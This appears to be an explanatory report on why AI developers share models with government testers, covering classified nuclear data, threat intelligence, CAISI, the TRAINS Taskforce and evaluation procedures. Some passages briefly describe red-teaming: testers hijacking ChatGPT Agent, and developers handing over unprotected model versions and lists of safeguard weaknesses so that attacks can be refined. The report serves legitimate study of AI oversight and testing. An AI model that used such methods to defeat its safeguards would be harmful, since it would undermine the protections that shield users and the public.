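# Classified national-security expertise as a reason for AI developers to cooperate with governments

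## What does the government offer, and what does a developer give in return?

In the United States and Britain, government specialists test some of the most capable AI models before their public release, mostly under voluntary agreements with the developers. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both say they cooperate partly because of what governments know. Governments have information about weapons, espionage and war that a private company cannot lawfully obtain or could not easily work out. They can offer the use of this knowledge as an inducement to cooperate, without requiring cooperation or paying for it.

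The agreements that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI reached in May 2026 with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, illustrate a typical exchange. The developer provides a model that it has not released. Evaluators from several agencies may take part in the tests, and the agreements also support testing in classified environments, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. There, specialists can compare the model's answers with classified information, which only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see. The developer receives feedback, but some of the reasons behind it must remain classified.

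It is easier to document cases where a developer shares an unreleased model, or where a government tests a model using classified knowledge, than cases where both happen. In the best-known case involving classified knowledge, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing Claude models in April 2024, but those models were already public.

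### Four things called expertise

"Expertise" covers at least four different goods here, and a developer could replace some of them much more easily than others.

Of the things the government offers, secret facts are the hardest for a developer to get elsewhere. US law treats information about nuclear weapons as Restricted Data, which is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. A company therefore has trouble even assembling an answer key to test whether its model gives dangerous answers about warheads. Anthropic said it went to the NNSA because this information is sensitive, and that such evaluations are hard for a private company to do alone.

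Governments also hold secret intelligence about which adversaries are trying to build a weapon, how far they have got and what is holding them back. Developers may need this intelligence to assess the risks of their models. In the *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic assessed whether the model could raise a second-tier state bioweapons programme to the level of a first-tier one. It concluded that the model could not, but called the conclusion less clear than it would like. It had a limited understanding of the threat actors and of how a model's abilities would turn into real-world risk, partly because of "information access restrictions". A company gains little by admitting this in its own safety documentation, so the admission is better evidence that developers need the intelligence than the thanks they give their government partners.

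A third good is specialists and their methods, which account for much of the benefit that companies have described publicly. NIST describes CAISI's staff as scientists with expertise in machine learning and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how a CAISI team broke into ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, by combining ordinary software flaws with an attack that hijacks the AI agent. Nothing in that account depends on a state secret. People with these skills are scarce, but a company can hire them or pay outsiders, and both OpenAI and Anthropic also use other external testers. A developer therefore has a decent outside option for this good, meaning what it can still get if it leaves the arrangement.

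The fourth thing the government offers is access to computers and rooms approved for classified material, which classified tests require. Anthropic believed that the NNSA project was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic used an existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use. Private firms can evidently supply some of the equipment, while the government decides who may enter the facilities and what they may bring.

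No single agency holds all of these goods. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre (under its newest name) will lead *unclassified* evaluations and coordinate with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. So the body that signs the agreement with a developer contributes mainly skilled testers and depends on other agencies for most of the secrets. Praise for a government's "national security expertise" may therefore refer more to testing skill than to secrets. OpenAI uses the phrase in an account of two projects, on agent security and biological misuse, in which the visible work consisted of skilled attacks on software and safeguards.

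### What the developer hands over

First, a developer gives the government access to a model for pre-deployment testing, which means evaluating the model before its release. NIST reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. That total also includes evaluations made after release.

Developers also often supply models with reduced safeguards, meaning that they have weakened or removed the models' refusals or filters. Testers learn little about what a model can do when it refuses to answer. These versions also help with red-teaming, which is testing a system by trying to make it fail or do harm. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that the company provided versions ranging from wholly unprotected to fully protected, so that testers could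 develop an attack on the unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences.

Anthropic also gave government testers documentation of its safeguards' design, their known vulnerabilities and its detailed content rules, down to specific prohibited requests. It let them see live scores from its classifiers, the automated systems that label content as concerning or benign. OpenAI let British testers read the reasoning of its internal safety monitors and switched off the enforcement system that bans abusive accounts.

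All of this takes engineers away from other work. Anthropic kept daily communication channels open with the testers during critical phases. OpenAI's teams met their British counterparts about once a week between May and August 2025 and built special configurations of the product for the British teams to attack.

The developer's risks are harder to measure. One is a leak. A list of known weaknesses is as useful for breaking a safeguard as for fixing it, and the material would be valuable to a thief because, as OpenAI points out, real attackers would not have the access it gave the British testers.

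In June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI, which had already previewed the model's capabilities to the government, complied and delayed the wider release, though it said that a staggered release was not its preferred method. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that the administration had lifted the restrictions. A White House official disputed that this was a "green light", saying that companies need no such permission.

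A delay of about two weeks is a modest burden. The precedent of showing officials a model early may matter more, because it gives them a chance to object to the model, whether or not any law lets them stop its release.

### Inducement, duty and contract

Unlike a legal duty, an inducement carries no penalty for refusal; the company only loses the benefit. In May 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described CAISI in similar terms, as a place where a company could have a model checked. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes him as adding, "we're not going to regulate it."

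Developers also have duties beyond the voluntary agreements. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 refers to the company's compliance framework for regimes such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. External testing is part of that framework, so a company's use of outside evaluators is no longer purely voluntary.

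The government used harsher compulsion in June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic disputed the order but had to take the models offline, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI, by contrast, described its limited release of GPT-5.6 that month as voluntary.

Government contracts are a third kind of relationship, in which the state is a paying customer. In November 2024, while the NNSA was testing Claude, Anthropic launched a partnership with Palantir and Amazon Web Services to offer Claude to US intelligence agencies. OpenAI had deals with the Treasury Department and NASA, among others.

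The three roles are distinct in principle, but the same companies deal with the same government in all of them. A developer that shares an unreleased model may want the nuclear agency's advice, but it may also want to stay on good terms with a large customer or prevent an order like the one Anthropic received. The fact that a developer cooperates doesn't show which of these motives led it to do so, which makes it harder to judge how much the expertise is worth.

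### The agencies and their names

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is developers' main point of contact in the US government. It convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of agencies that help test models. The NNSA provides nuclear expertise. The UK AI Security Institute, CAISI's British counterpart, says it works with developers to inform governments about AI's risks and to help companies secure their systems.

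Both national institutes have changed their names, the American one twice:

- August 2024: NIST announces the first agreements of the US AI Safety Institute, with Anthropic and OpenAI.
- 20 November 2024: The institute forms the TRAINS Taskforce, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.
- 5 December 2024: OpenAI releases its o1 model, the subject of joint US and British tests in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.
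- February 2025: The British AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute.
- 3 June 2025: Lutnick renames the US institute CAISI, as MeriTalk reported.
- 5 May 2026: CAISI announces its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- June 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which calls for a framework for voluntary early access to new models.
- 3 August 2026: The White House declares that framework final without publishing it, as Wang reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026).
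- 29 September 2026: Trump makes "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, as Compton reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).
- By 12 October 2026: CAISI has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

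CAISI remains the handier name for the centre, including after its second renaming.

The US centre is small and unsettled. It has no statute of its own, although a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 that would give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. By November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, and its officials had recently been told to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Some observers fear political interference with its findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money.

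### Lasting leverage or a security-only role

Two rival answers are available to the question of what the exchange gives a government.

On one view, classified expertise gives a government lasting leverage, because a developer that refuses further concessions could lose access to something it cannot replace. If models keep getting more capable, companies will find it harder to show that a model falls short of a dangerous threshold, as Anthropic already found with Opus 4.5, and they will rely more on secret facts and intelligence about adversaries. The government could then ask for longer access, changes to a model or a later launch. OpenAI argues that testing the most advanced systems takes expertise, resources and access that no US state can fully match, and it wants CAISI to provide that capacity over the long term. But it makes this argument as part of a campaign for a single national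 set of rules, which it has commercial reasons to prefer.

On the second answer, the government gets a role in security testing and little else. According to the remit on its official page, CAISI's evaluations of national-security risks focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Developers then give what those tests require and keep the rest of their decisions to themselves. CAISI's renaming in 2025 fits this reading, and Carvao (2025) interpreted it as a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation. The written remit is better evidence than the new name, which is only a weak indication of what testers do from day to day.

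The answers overlap, since a government could have leverage within a narrow remit. Clear evidence of broader leverage would be a developer making a concession beyond security testing for fear of losing access to the government's expertise. The most obvious candidate, the staggered release of GPT-5.6, is weak evidence. The officials who asked for it cited security concerns, and the Commerce Department had forced a rival's models off the market that same month, which gave OpenAI a stronger reason to agree than the possible loss of a testing partner.

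## Why can a developer not test for some weapons risks by itself?

To test whether its model could help someone build a weapon, a developer needs to know whether the model's answers are right. In most subjects it can look up the right answers or hire someone who knows them, but in nuclear weapons design they are often secret by law. A company that worked them out itself could end up with information it is not allowed to share even among its own staff.

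### The grading problem

Suppose a tester asks a model to solve a problem in warhead design, and the model replies with three pages of fluent physics, including dimensions and quantities. One wrong number may make the whole design useless. A tester who doesn't know the right number will probably score the answer on how expert it sounds, and nothing in the test results would expose a mistake. The company may then block harmless material or hold back a model unnecessarily because the tester mistook a useless answer for real help, or release a dangerous model because the tester dismissed an answer that was correct.

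A developer testing a model for weapons risks may not know which questions to ask. A competent engineer could manage many stages of a weapons programme without help, so a model adds most to the danger at the stages where programmes get stuck. Weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies keep much of what they know about those stages secret, and without that knowledge a developer may write difficult questions about stages where a model's help matters less.

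Even an expert's grade on a model's answer can be sensitive. Some of the bomb designs that circulate in public are wrong, so a government physicist who marks one as correct reveals that it would work.

Grading is hard even in fields with less secrecy. When specialists in chemical and biological defence tested Claude Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic, reviewers found scale errors of tenfold or more, and yield and dose figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. Two chemistry experts rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, but a third gave it zero on a scale of 0 to 4.

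A company can try to settle that sort of disagreement by consulting more experts or running a laboratory experiment, but it can't do this for a warhead. The United States has not carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1992, and government laboratories hold the records of earlier tests that a physicist would want when checking a design.

If a developer trained its model to refuse anything close to nuclear weapons, it would not have to grade the model's answers, but it would also turn away students and reactor engineers. The developer would still not know what the model could do for someone who broke through the refusals. Refusing more selectively requires knowing what is dangerous, which is why Anthropic built its nuclear classifier with the NNSA.

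### Secret from birth

Congress created the category of Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which carried the secrecy rules of the wartime bomb project into peacetime, according to *Security Classification of Information*, a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines the category as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Data stays in the category unless the government removes it.

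The Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson point out in *AI “Born Secret”?* that Restricted Data is secret from the start, whereas most classified information is open until an official decides to classify it. Anyone who communicates or receives Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so, can face a fine and prison. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop a person who is about to break the Atomic Energy Act.

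A company's physicists could therefore create Restricted Data just by getting the answers right. Without access to classified information, they might not know they had done so.

A company needs a facility clearance as well as cleared staff before it can lawfully hold classified material on its own site. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company for that clearance, and officials look into foreign ownership before granting it. Hiring a retired weapons designer doesn't get around these requirements, because the designer is still bound to secrecy after leaving the job.

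*United States v. Progressive* (1979) is the best-known test of whether the government can suppress information that someone has worked out privately. The writer Howard Morland had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish his account. The government argued that although the science was public, the article was dangerous because it combined concepts that nobody had disclosed together before. A federal judge, with some apprehension, granted a preliminary injunction. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper printed a letter with similar information, and the magazine then published the article.

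No appeals court ruled on whether the injunction was lawful. The case shows that a judge was once willing to stop publication, but that the injunction achieved little once other people had reached the same conclusions.

Officials have also applied the doctrine outside the courts. The government classified SILEX, a privately developed process for enriching uranium, under the Act. The director of the Energy Department's classification office knew of at least one other such case, which also involved a laser enrichment technology, according to a correction Secrecy News published after calling SILEX the only one.

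A model may piece together weapons information from public sources as Morland did, but faster. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model's instructions for building a nuclear bomb could well count as communicating Restricted Data, even if the model used only public sources. Federal authorities could subpoena the developer to examine what its model produces. The trained parameters of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, might themselves be Restricted Data if users could extract the information from them, and the developer could not take them back after release. The developer of a closed model can filter its answers, so perhaps only the answers would be Restricted Data.

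This is a prediction about what courts would do, and it relies on a trial judge's ruling that does not bind other courts. A prosecutor would also have to prove the developer's state of mind. Zhang and Henderson think this may be easier than it sounds, for two reasons. The judge in 1979 more or less inferred the publisher's "reason to believe" from the danger of the information, and AI companies have publicly warned that their models might soon pose such risks.

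A developer that tested its own model and found a working nuclear weapon design would have even less room to claim ignorance. Testing a model for nuclear risks privately therefore also carries a legal risk. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) can provide both a lawful setting for the tests and the expertise to judge the results.

### What developers found when they tried

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes an attempt to test for nuclear risks without using secret information. Nine specialists, whom the company had screened for industry and government experience, tried to get help with nuclear or radiological weapons in 42 conversations with a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. The final ratings were low risk for 32 conversations and medium for 10. Four conversations were initially rated high, but further reviewers lowered those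 ratings.

Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at MIT, wrote two multiple-choice tests. One had 222 questions on nuclear engineering. The other had 87 questions that required expert and tacit knowledge, on topics from stealing medical isotopes to developing an improvised nuclear device. The release version of o1 scored 70% on the second test.

OpenAI concluded that this version could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon. But it added that it had used no classified information or Restricted Data, which limited its ability to assess certain steps in weapons development, and that a comprehensive evaluation would require collaboration with the Energy Department. This limitation matters most for the four conversations with lowered ratings. The second group of reviewers had no more access to classified information than the first, so they could correct careless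 judgements but could not supply facts that both groups lacked.

Four months later, OpenAI dropped nuclear risk from the risks it rates at each major release. Its policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Nuclear and radiological capability became a "Research Category", for areas that don't meet the criteria for tracking. If a model showed a dangerous ability there, OpenAI would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government, while allowing for the complexity of handling classified information.

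OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It says that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context", and gives this as a reason for concentrating on biology and chemistry. Another reason it gives is that a bomb-maker also needs fissile material and specialised equipment.

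The system cards of September 2026 contain less public information about nuclear risk than the o1 card did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement, but gives no nuclear rating. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a long section on chemical and biological weapons but none on nuclear weapons. Anthropic's models may still have been tested for nuclear risk, since the NNSA has examined a succession of Claude models.

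These statements are good evidence that companies cannot do all the testing for weapons risks alone. They are weaker evidence that companies feel an urgent need for help, because saying they cannot study a risk also gives them a convenient reason not to publish results.

### How exclusive is the government's knowledge?

The size of the gap depends largely on how a tester can find out the right answer.

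In cybersecurity, the tester can often check whether a model's attack works by running it on a copy of the target. This takes skill but no classified information, and in its update on critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI said it planned to have both government agencies and AI safety organisations test Astra's abilities. Governments can help more with information about who the attackers are and how they operate. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls for governments to share classified threat intelligence with AI companies, which face hostile states that no single company can deal with alone. Some of the co-authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing, and they disclose that their recommendations could enlarge its market. Their case for government intelligence is more credible because their firm cannot supply that intelligence.

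Biology has a large open literature and many civilian specialists. SecureBio, a research organisation, gave OpenAI 322 questions about laboratory problems in virology. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on this test, and GPT-6 Astra scored about 56%. For another test, an academic gave OpenAI unpublished measurements of how three bat coronaviruses enter cells. OpenAI could therefore check the model's answers against data the model could not have read, without needing a government to provide it.

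Tests with private answer keys have other faults. In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on 33 questions about biological weapons written by staff at the consultancy Deloitte, but judged the scores unreliable because they depended on human graders. Anthropic has also come to doubt that a SecureBio test on evading DNA screening shows much about whether the designed DNA would work in a living cell. More secrecy would not fix either problem. Better experiments might, but a responsible company can't make a bioweapon to check whether the design works.

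US officials thought that unclassified testing in biology was not enough. A presidential memorandum of October 2024 called for a plan for classified evaluations of biological threats and a pilot programme with facilities to run them, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024). The Department of Homeland Security was to supply threat information and help interpret the results. Anthropic said it lacked this kind of knowledge when it assessed Opus 4.5.

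Chemistry falls between biology and nuclear weapons in how much a developer can test by itself. OpenAI hired biosecurity and chemistry experts from Signature Science, a private firm with national-security clients, to test whether o1 could help with new chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's later system cards use biological tests as the indicator for both kinds of weapon, so they contain less direct evidence about chemistry.

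| Field | What governments can add | Private or academic alternatives | Strength of the monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Restricted Data, records of past tests, cleared laboratories | Nuclear engineers working from open sources | Very strong for weapons design |
| Chemical | Classified defence research, intelligence on foreign programmes | Signature Science, academic and industrial chemists | Moderate |
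| Biological | Threat intelligence, facilities for classified tests | SecureBio, Deloitte, Signature Science, university laboratories | Moderate, and mostly in intelligence |
| Cyber | Intelligence on state attackers, undisclosed software flaws | Irregular, independent researchers, in-house teams | Weak for testing skill, strong for intelligence |
| Conventional military | Performance of current weapons, war plans, recent operational experience | Defence contractors, retired officers, research bodies such as RAND | Strong for current weapons and plans, weak for general knowledge |
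| Loss of control | Testing staff and computing power, but no comparable store of secrets | METR, Redwood Research, universities, the developers themselves | Very weak |

The judgement on conventional military matters is the least certain, because OpenAI does not track this area. Anthropic mentions weapons development only as one of several fields in which automated research could threaten international security. Private sources of expertise also depend partly on the government. A defence contractor often knows how a current missile performs because the government gave its staff security clearance, and it cannot pass the details to an AI company.

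Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. For this risk, the developer already has the most important evidence, the model itself, and can share it with whomever it likes. For example, Anthropic had METR, a non-profit research group, test how far Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research. The field lacks settled measures of loss of control, and OpenAI calls most of its risk tiers for it "exploratory", but classified archives do not contain the missing measures.

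### If the physics is public

A developer has more reason to cooperate with a government when it can't get comparable expertise elsewhere. That reason should be strongest for nuclear risks, where the alternatives are poorest, and weakest for loss of control. The companies' behaviour partly fits this pattern. They buy biological tests from private firms, while OpenAI said in the nuclear section of its o1 system card that it needed the Energy Department.

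One objection is that nuclear weapon design is no longer very secret. WIRED's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* pointed out that the original science is 80 years old and that North Korea built a bomb without a chatbot's help. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who called himself a below-average physics student, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information. Zhang and Henderson, who describe his case and Morland's, wonder whether restricting information is still the right approach if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct the secrets.

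The objection weakens the claim that only the government can test a model's grasp of basic principles. A university physicist can tell whether a model understands fission, and Hecla's questions show how much an outsider can test. The objection does less to weaken the claim that only the government can reliably grade a model's answers about bomb design. Libraries contain both sound and mistaken claims on the subject, and the government can check them against its own designs and test records. Outsiders can't use even Phillips's work as a reference for grading, because the government classified it. The more of the physics is public, the more of it a model's training data probably includes, which makes a competent grader more useful.

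A more serious objection to the argument for cooperation is that fissile material is hard to obtain. If that stops most would-be bomb-makers, a developer may reasonably decide that it doesn't need a precise answer about warhead design. Developers can release models without a nuclear rating, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. The government's monopoly makes its nuclear help hard to replace, but doesn't ensure that companies will want it.

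Biology is almost the reverse case. Both companies already treat their best models as possibly able to help a novice make a known biological weapon, so both maintain expensive safeguards. They need to assess this risk before every major release, and they can buy most of the testing privately. But they can't buy secret intelligence about adversaries, so access to it may give them a stronger reason to cooperate than access to nuclear secrets, even though the government's monopoly is much weaker in biology as a whole.

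## How does the TRAINS Taskforce bring agencies to a developer's model?

Since 2024 the US government has offered developers a single office, CAISI, which brings in specialists from the agencies that hold nuclear secrets, intelligence on foreign weapons programmes and knowledge of how state hackers work. Without it, a developer that wanted its model checked against all three would have to approach several agencies, each with its own rules about who may see what. The agencies first took part under presidential orders, which President Trump cancelled in June 2026. The arrangement now depends more on each agency's willingness to help.

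### Who was to test for what

Section 3.3 of President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called NSM-25, gave agencies instructions and deadlines but let developers refuse to take part.

The Commerce Department, acting through CAISI, became developers' "primary United States Government point of contact". It was to lead "voluntary unclassified pre-deployment safety testing" for risks including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and autonomy (a model's ability to act without human direction). Biden assigned nuclear risk to the Energy Department instead. Other agencies were to add "complementary voluntary classified testing" in the fields they knew best.

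| Risk | Unclassified tests | Classified tests | First deadline for the classified work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Commerce, through CAISI | National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic espionage | February 2025 |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy, through the NNSA | Energy, through the NNSA | February 2025 |
| Chemical and biological | Commerce, through CAISI | Energy, with Homeland Security and CAISI | May 2025, for a plan only |
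| Autonomy | Commerce, through CAISI | No agency named | None |

Responsibility for chemical and biological risks was the least clear. The Department of Homeland Security's role was closer to that of an adviser, although *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development* (Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2024) describes it as responsible for them. It was to supply threat information and judge whether proposed classified tests were feasible. The Energy Department was to provide the facilities, and both departments were to plan the tests with CAISI, so the classified work required all three to agree.

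The planners also had to make sure nobody would mistake the tests for weapons development. If a government laboratory asks a model how to make a pathogen deadlier and then checks whether the answer works, another country could suspect a secret bioweapons programme, which an international treaty forbids. The NNSA doesn't have this problem, because the United States openly maintains nuclear weapons.

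Biden kept CAISI out of decisions about what the government should buy. An agency that wanted to use a model for national-security work had to do its own evaluation. A developer might find it easier to reveal a model's weaknesses to a body that isn't a potential customer. But the separation was limited, because CAISI was also supposed to share its findings with other agencies, some of which were customers.

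Even the earliest deadline in the table fell a month after Biden left office. His officials designed the system, and a new administration with different views on AI had to decide how much of it to build.

### What replaced Biden's orders

Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance on 5 June in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the change criticized "ideological mandates" and dependence on single suppliers, neither of which has much to do with testing for weapons risks.

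Trump's memorandum has no public equivalent of Biden's division of labour. It does not assign any agency to test commercial models for nuclear, chemical or biological risks, and Trump did not address it to the Commerce secretary. Most of its provisions on testing concern AI systems the government itself uses. Trump also ordered a classified annex, which may include some of what the public text omits.

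The nearest thing to the old arrangement is Trump's instruction to the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the head of the NSA. He gave them 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect advanced AI from theft. One threat he mentioned was distillation, in which a rival copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The agencies may offer threat intelligence, joint red-teaming, help with vetting staff, and security research "that the private sector cannot undertake alone".

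This is the kind of inducement CAISI offers, but CAISI has no stated part in it. The agencies have to coordinate their dealings with companies only "when practicable". The new partnerships can include threat intelligence, so they could compete with CAISI for developers' attention.

CAISI is now the main contact for developers because of a decision by the Commerce secretary, which NIST restated in May 2026. The secretary can direct CAISI's staff but cannot order the Energy Department or the NSA to lend CAISI their staff.

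### Who belongs to the taskforce

When NIST announced the TRAINS Taskforce on 20 November 2024, it presented the group as a way of carrying out NSM-25. CAISI chairs it. The founding members were:

- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including the agency that helps to defend civilian computer networks and infrastructure
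- the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency.

According to NIST, the members were to develop new evaluation methods and benchmarks, assess national-security risks together and carry out joint red-teaming. The work was to cover fields including nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Each member would lend expertise, equipment and resources, so the taskforce is more like a committee that draws on its members' staff than an agency with its own testers.

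The NSA is the only intelligence agency that NIST named as a founding member of the taskforce. Without the CIA, which collects intelligence on foreign weapons programmes, the founding members might have had trouble supplying the knowledge of adversaries that Anthropic lacked when it assessed Claude Opus 4.5.

The national laboratories are the most likely source of expertise on weapons, but NIST's announcement did not name the ten that had joined. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in Washington State identified itself as one of them. PNNL (2024) named its two representatives as Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist who leads a group on AI literacy, and Nathan Hodas, who leads the laboratory's investment in generative AI. Baweja expected to help find out, before models were deployed, whether they could be used for harmful activities, and Hodas expected the work to show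 which safeguards they might need. PNNL describes neither as a weapons specialist. They may be able to bring in colleagues who are, but a laboratory's membership of the taskforce doesn't by itself mean that a weapons specialist will examine a model.

The taskforce's future was uncertain at first. Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* pointed out that Trump, who had just won the election, planned to repeal the executive order behind the institute that chaired the taskforce. The taskforce survived the change of president, and NIST reported in May 2026 that it had "continued to expand" to more than ten agencies. It is unclear how much it grew, because counting every department and office that NIST named in 2024 already gives close to ten, and NIST did not name any new members.

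### An evaluation from start to finish

Nobody has published an account of one model going through every stage of the process. NIST's announcements and Biden's memorandum together give the likely sequence, although the memorandum's rules no longer bind the agencies.

The developer first signs an agreement with CAISI. It does not need a separate public agreement with each agency on the taskforce, so its lawyers have less work and its engineers have one set of contacts. Parrish and colleagues noted that ITI, a technology trade association, praised NSM-25 for giving the institute a prominent role.

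The developer then provides access to a model. In its announcements, NIST mentions access before release but no minimum notice. A company might comply with its agreement by giving CAISI a model two days before launch, though the testers could do little in that time.

According to NIST, developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so evidently not always. Biden wanted the nuclear testers to go further and test models both without significant modifications and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which is further training on selected material. A hostile government that stole a model could also fine-tune it, so testing only the ordinary version might understate the danger. But fine-tuning requires deeper access than a chat window provides, and NIST has not said whether developers allow it.

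NIST says other agencies "may participate" in testing, so CAISI can also test a model without them. For the nuclear tests, Biden asked for both automated evaluations, in which software gives the model a fixed set of questions, and a system that would let human specialists attack the model. Automated tests are quicker to repeat for each new model, while human testers can follow up on a strange or promising answer.

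Some test questions are secret, and uncleared employees might be able to read them if a tester typed them into a company's ordinary system, so the model has to run somewhere approved for classified material. NSM-25 called for "technical and legal tooling" to move private companies' models into such facilities quickly and securely. The technical part is installing and running a very large model on approved computers. The legal part presumably has to cover who may copy the model, who is liable if it leaks and what happens to it afterwards, since the company is putting its most valuable property in a building that most of its staff cannot enter.

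Biden gave the Energy Department 30 days to complete an initial nuclear evaluation. The 30 days started only when the NNSA had the model "at an appropriate classification level", so they did not include the time needed to install it at that level.

The last stage is feedback. Under NSM-25, agencies had to send their test results to CAISI within 30 days of finishing, subject to the rules on classified information. If CAISI or another agency decided that a model could seriously harm public safety, CAISI was to tell the developer and pass on any recommendations. A finding could therefore pass from a weapons scientist to an agency, then to CAISI and finally to the company, losing classified details along the way. An engineer without a clearance may learn only that the model gave a useful answer about a certain stage of the process.

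It could also arrive late. If an agency used the full 30 days for the nuclear evaluation and another 30 to report the results, two months would have passed before CAISI told the developer anything, and the company might already have released the model. Both deadlines were upper limits, and agencies could share urgent findings sooner. But since June 2026, no published presidential order has required them to share findings with CAISI at all.

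The developer decides what to do with the feedback. NIST says the agreements drive "voluntary product improvements", and neither its 2024 nor its 2026 announcement mentions a power to block a release.

### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

CAISI has agreements with five developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two in August 2024. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) explains that both are memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026.

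Both sets of agreements provide for joint research and for testing before and after release, but officials described their purposes differently. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* presented the 2024 agreements as research into capabilities, safety risks and ways to reduce them. CAISI planned to suggest safety improvements to the two companies in close collaboration with its British counterpart. In May 2026 NIST emphasised national security and added the aim of giving the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". It said the agreements supported testing in classified environments and were flexible enough to allow a rapid response to advances in AI. It did not mention the British institute.

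The two press releases may differ more than the agreements themselves do. The 2024 agreements could have allowed classified testing even though NIST did not publicize it.

Anthropic and OpenAI no longer operate under their original terms. A government spokesperson told Axios that their partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). CAISI had renegotiated the agreements to match the Commerce secretary's directions and Trump's AI Action Plan, as part of the broader change in the centre's mission.

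The renegotiation could be important evidence of the government's leverage, because both companies stayed after it changed the terms. Their staying would suggest some leverage if the new terms gave the government more, such as longer access or a right to test in classified facilities. If officials mainly dropped subjects that interested the previous administration, the companies would have had little reason to object. Outsiders can't tell which happened without the texts.

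If the count of more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 starts from the first agreements, CAISI averaged about two a month, which is respectable for such a small office. But the total is a poor measure of how much classified expertise developers received, because NIST did not break it down by company or risk, or say how many evaluations involved other agencies or took place in a classified setting.

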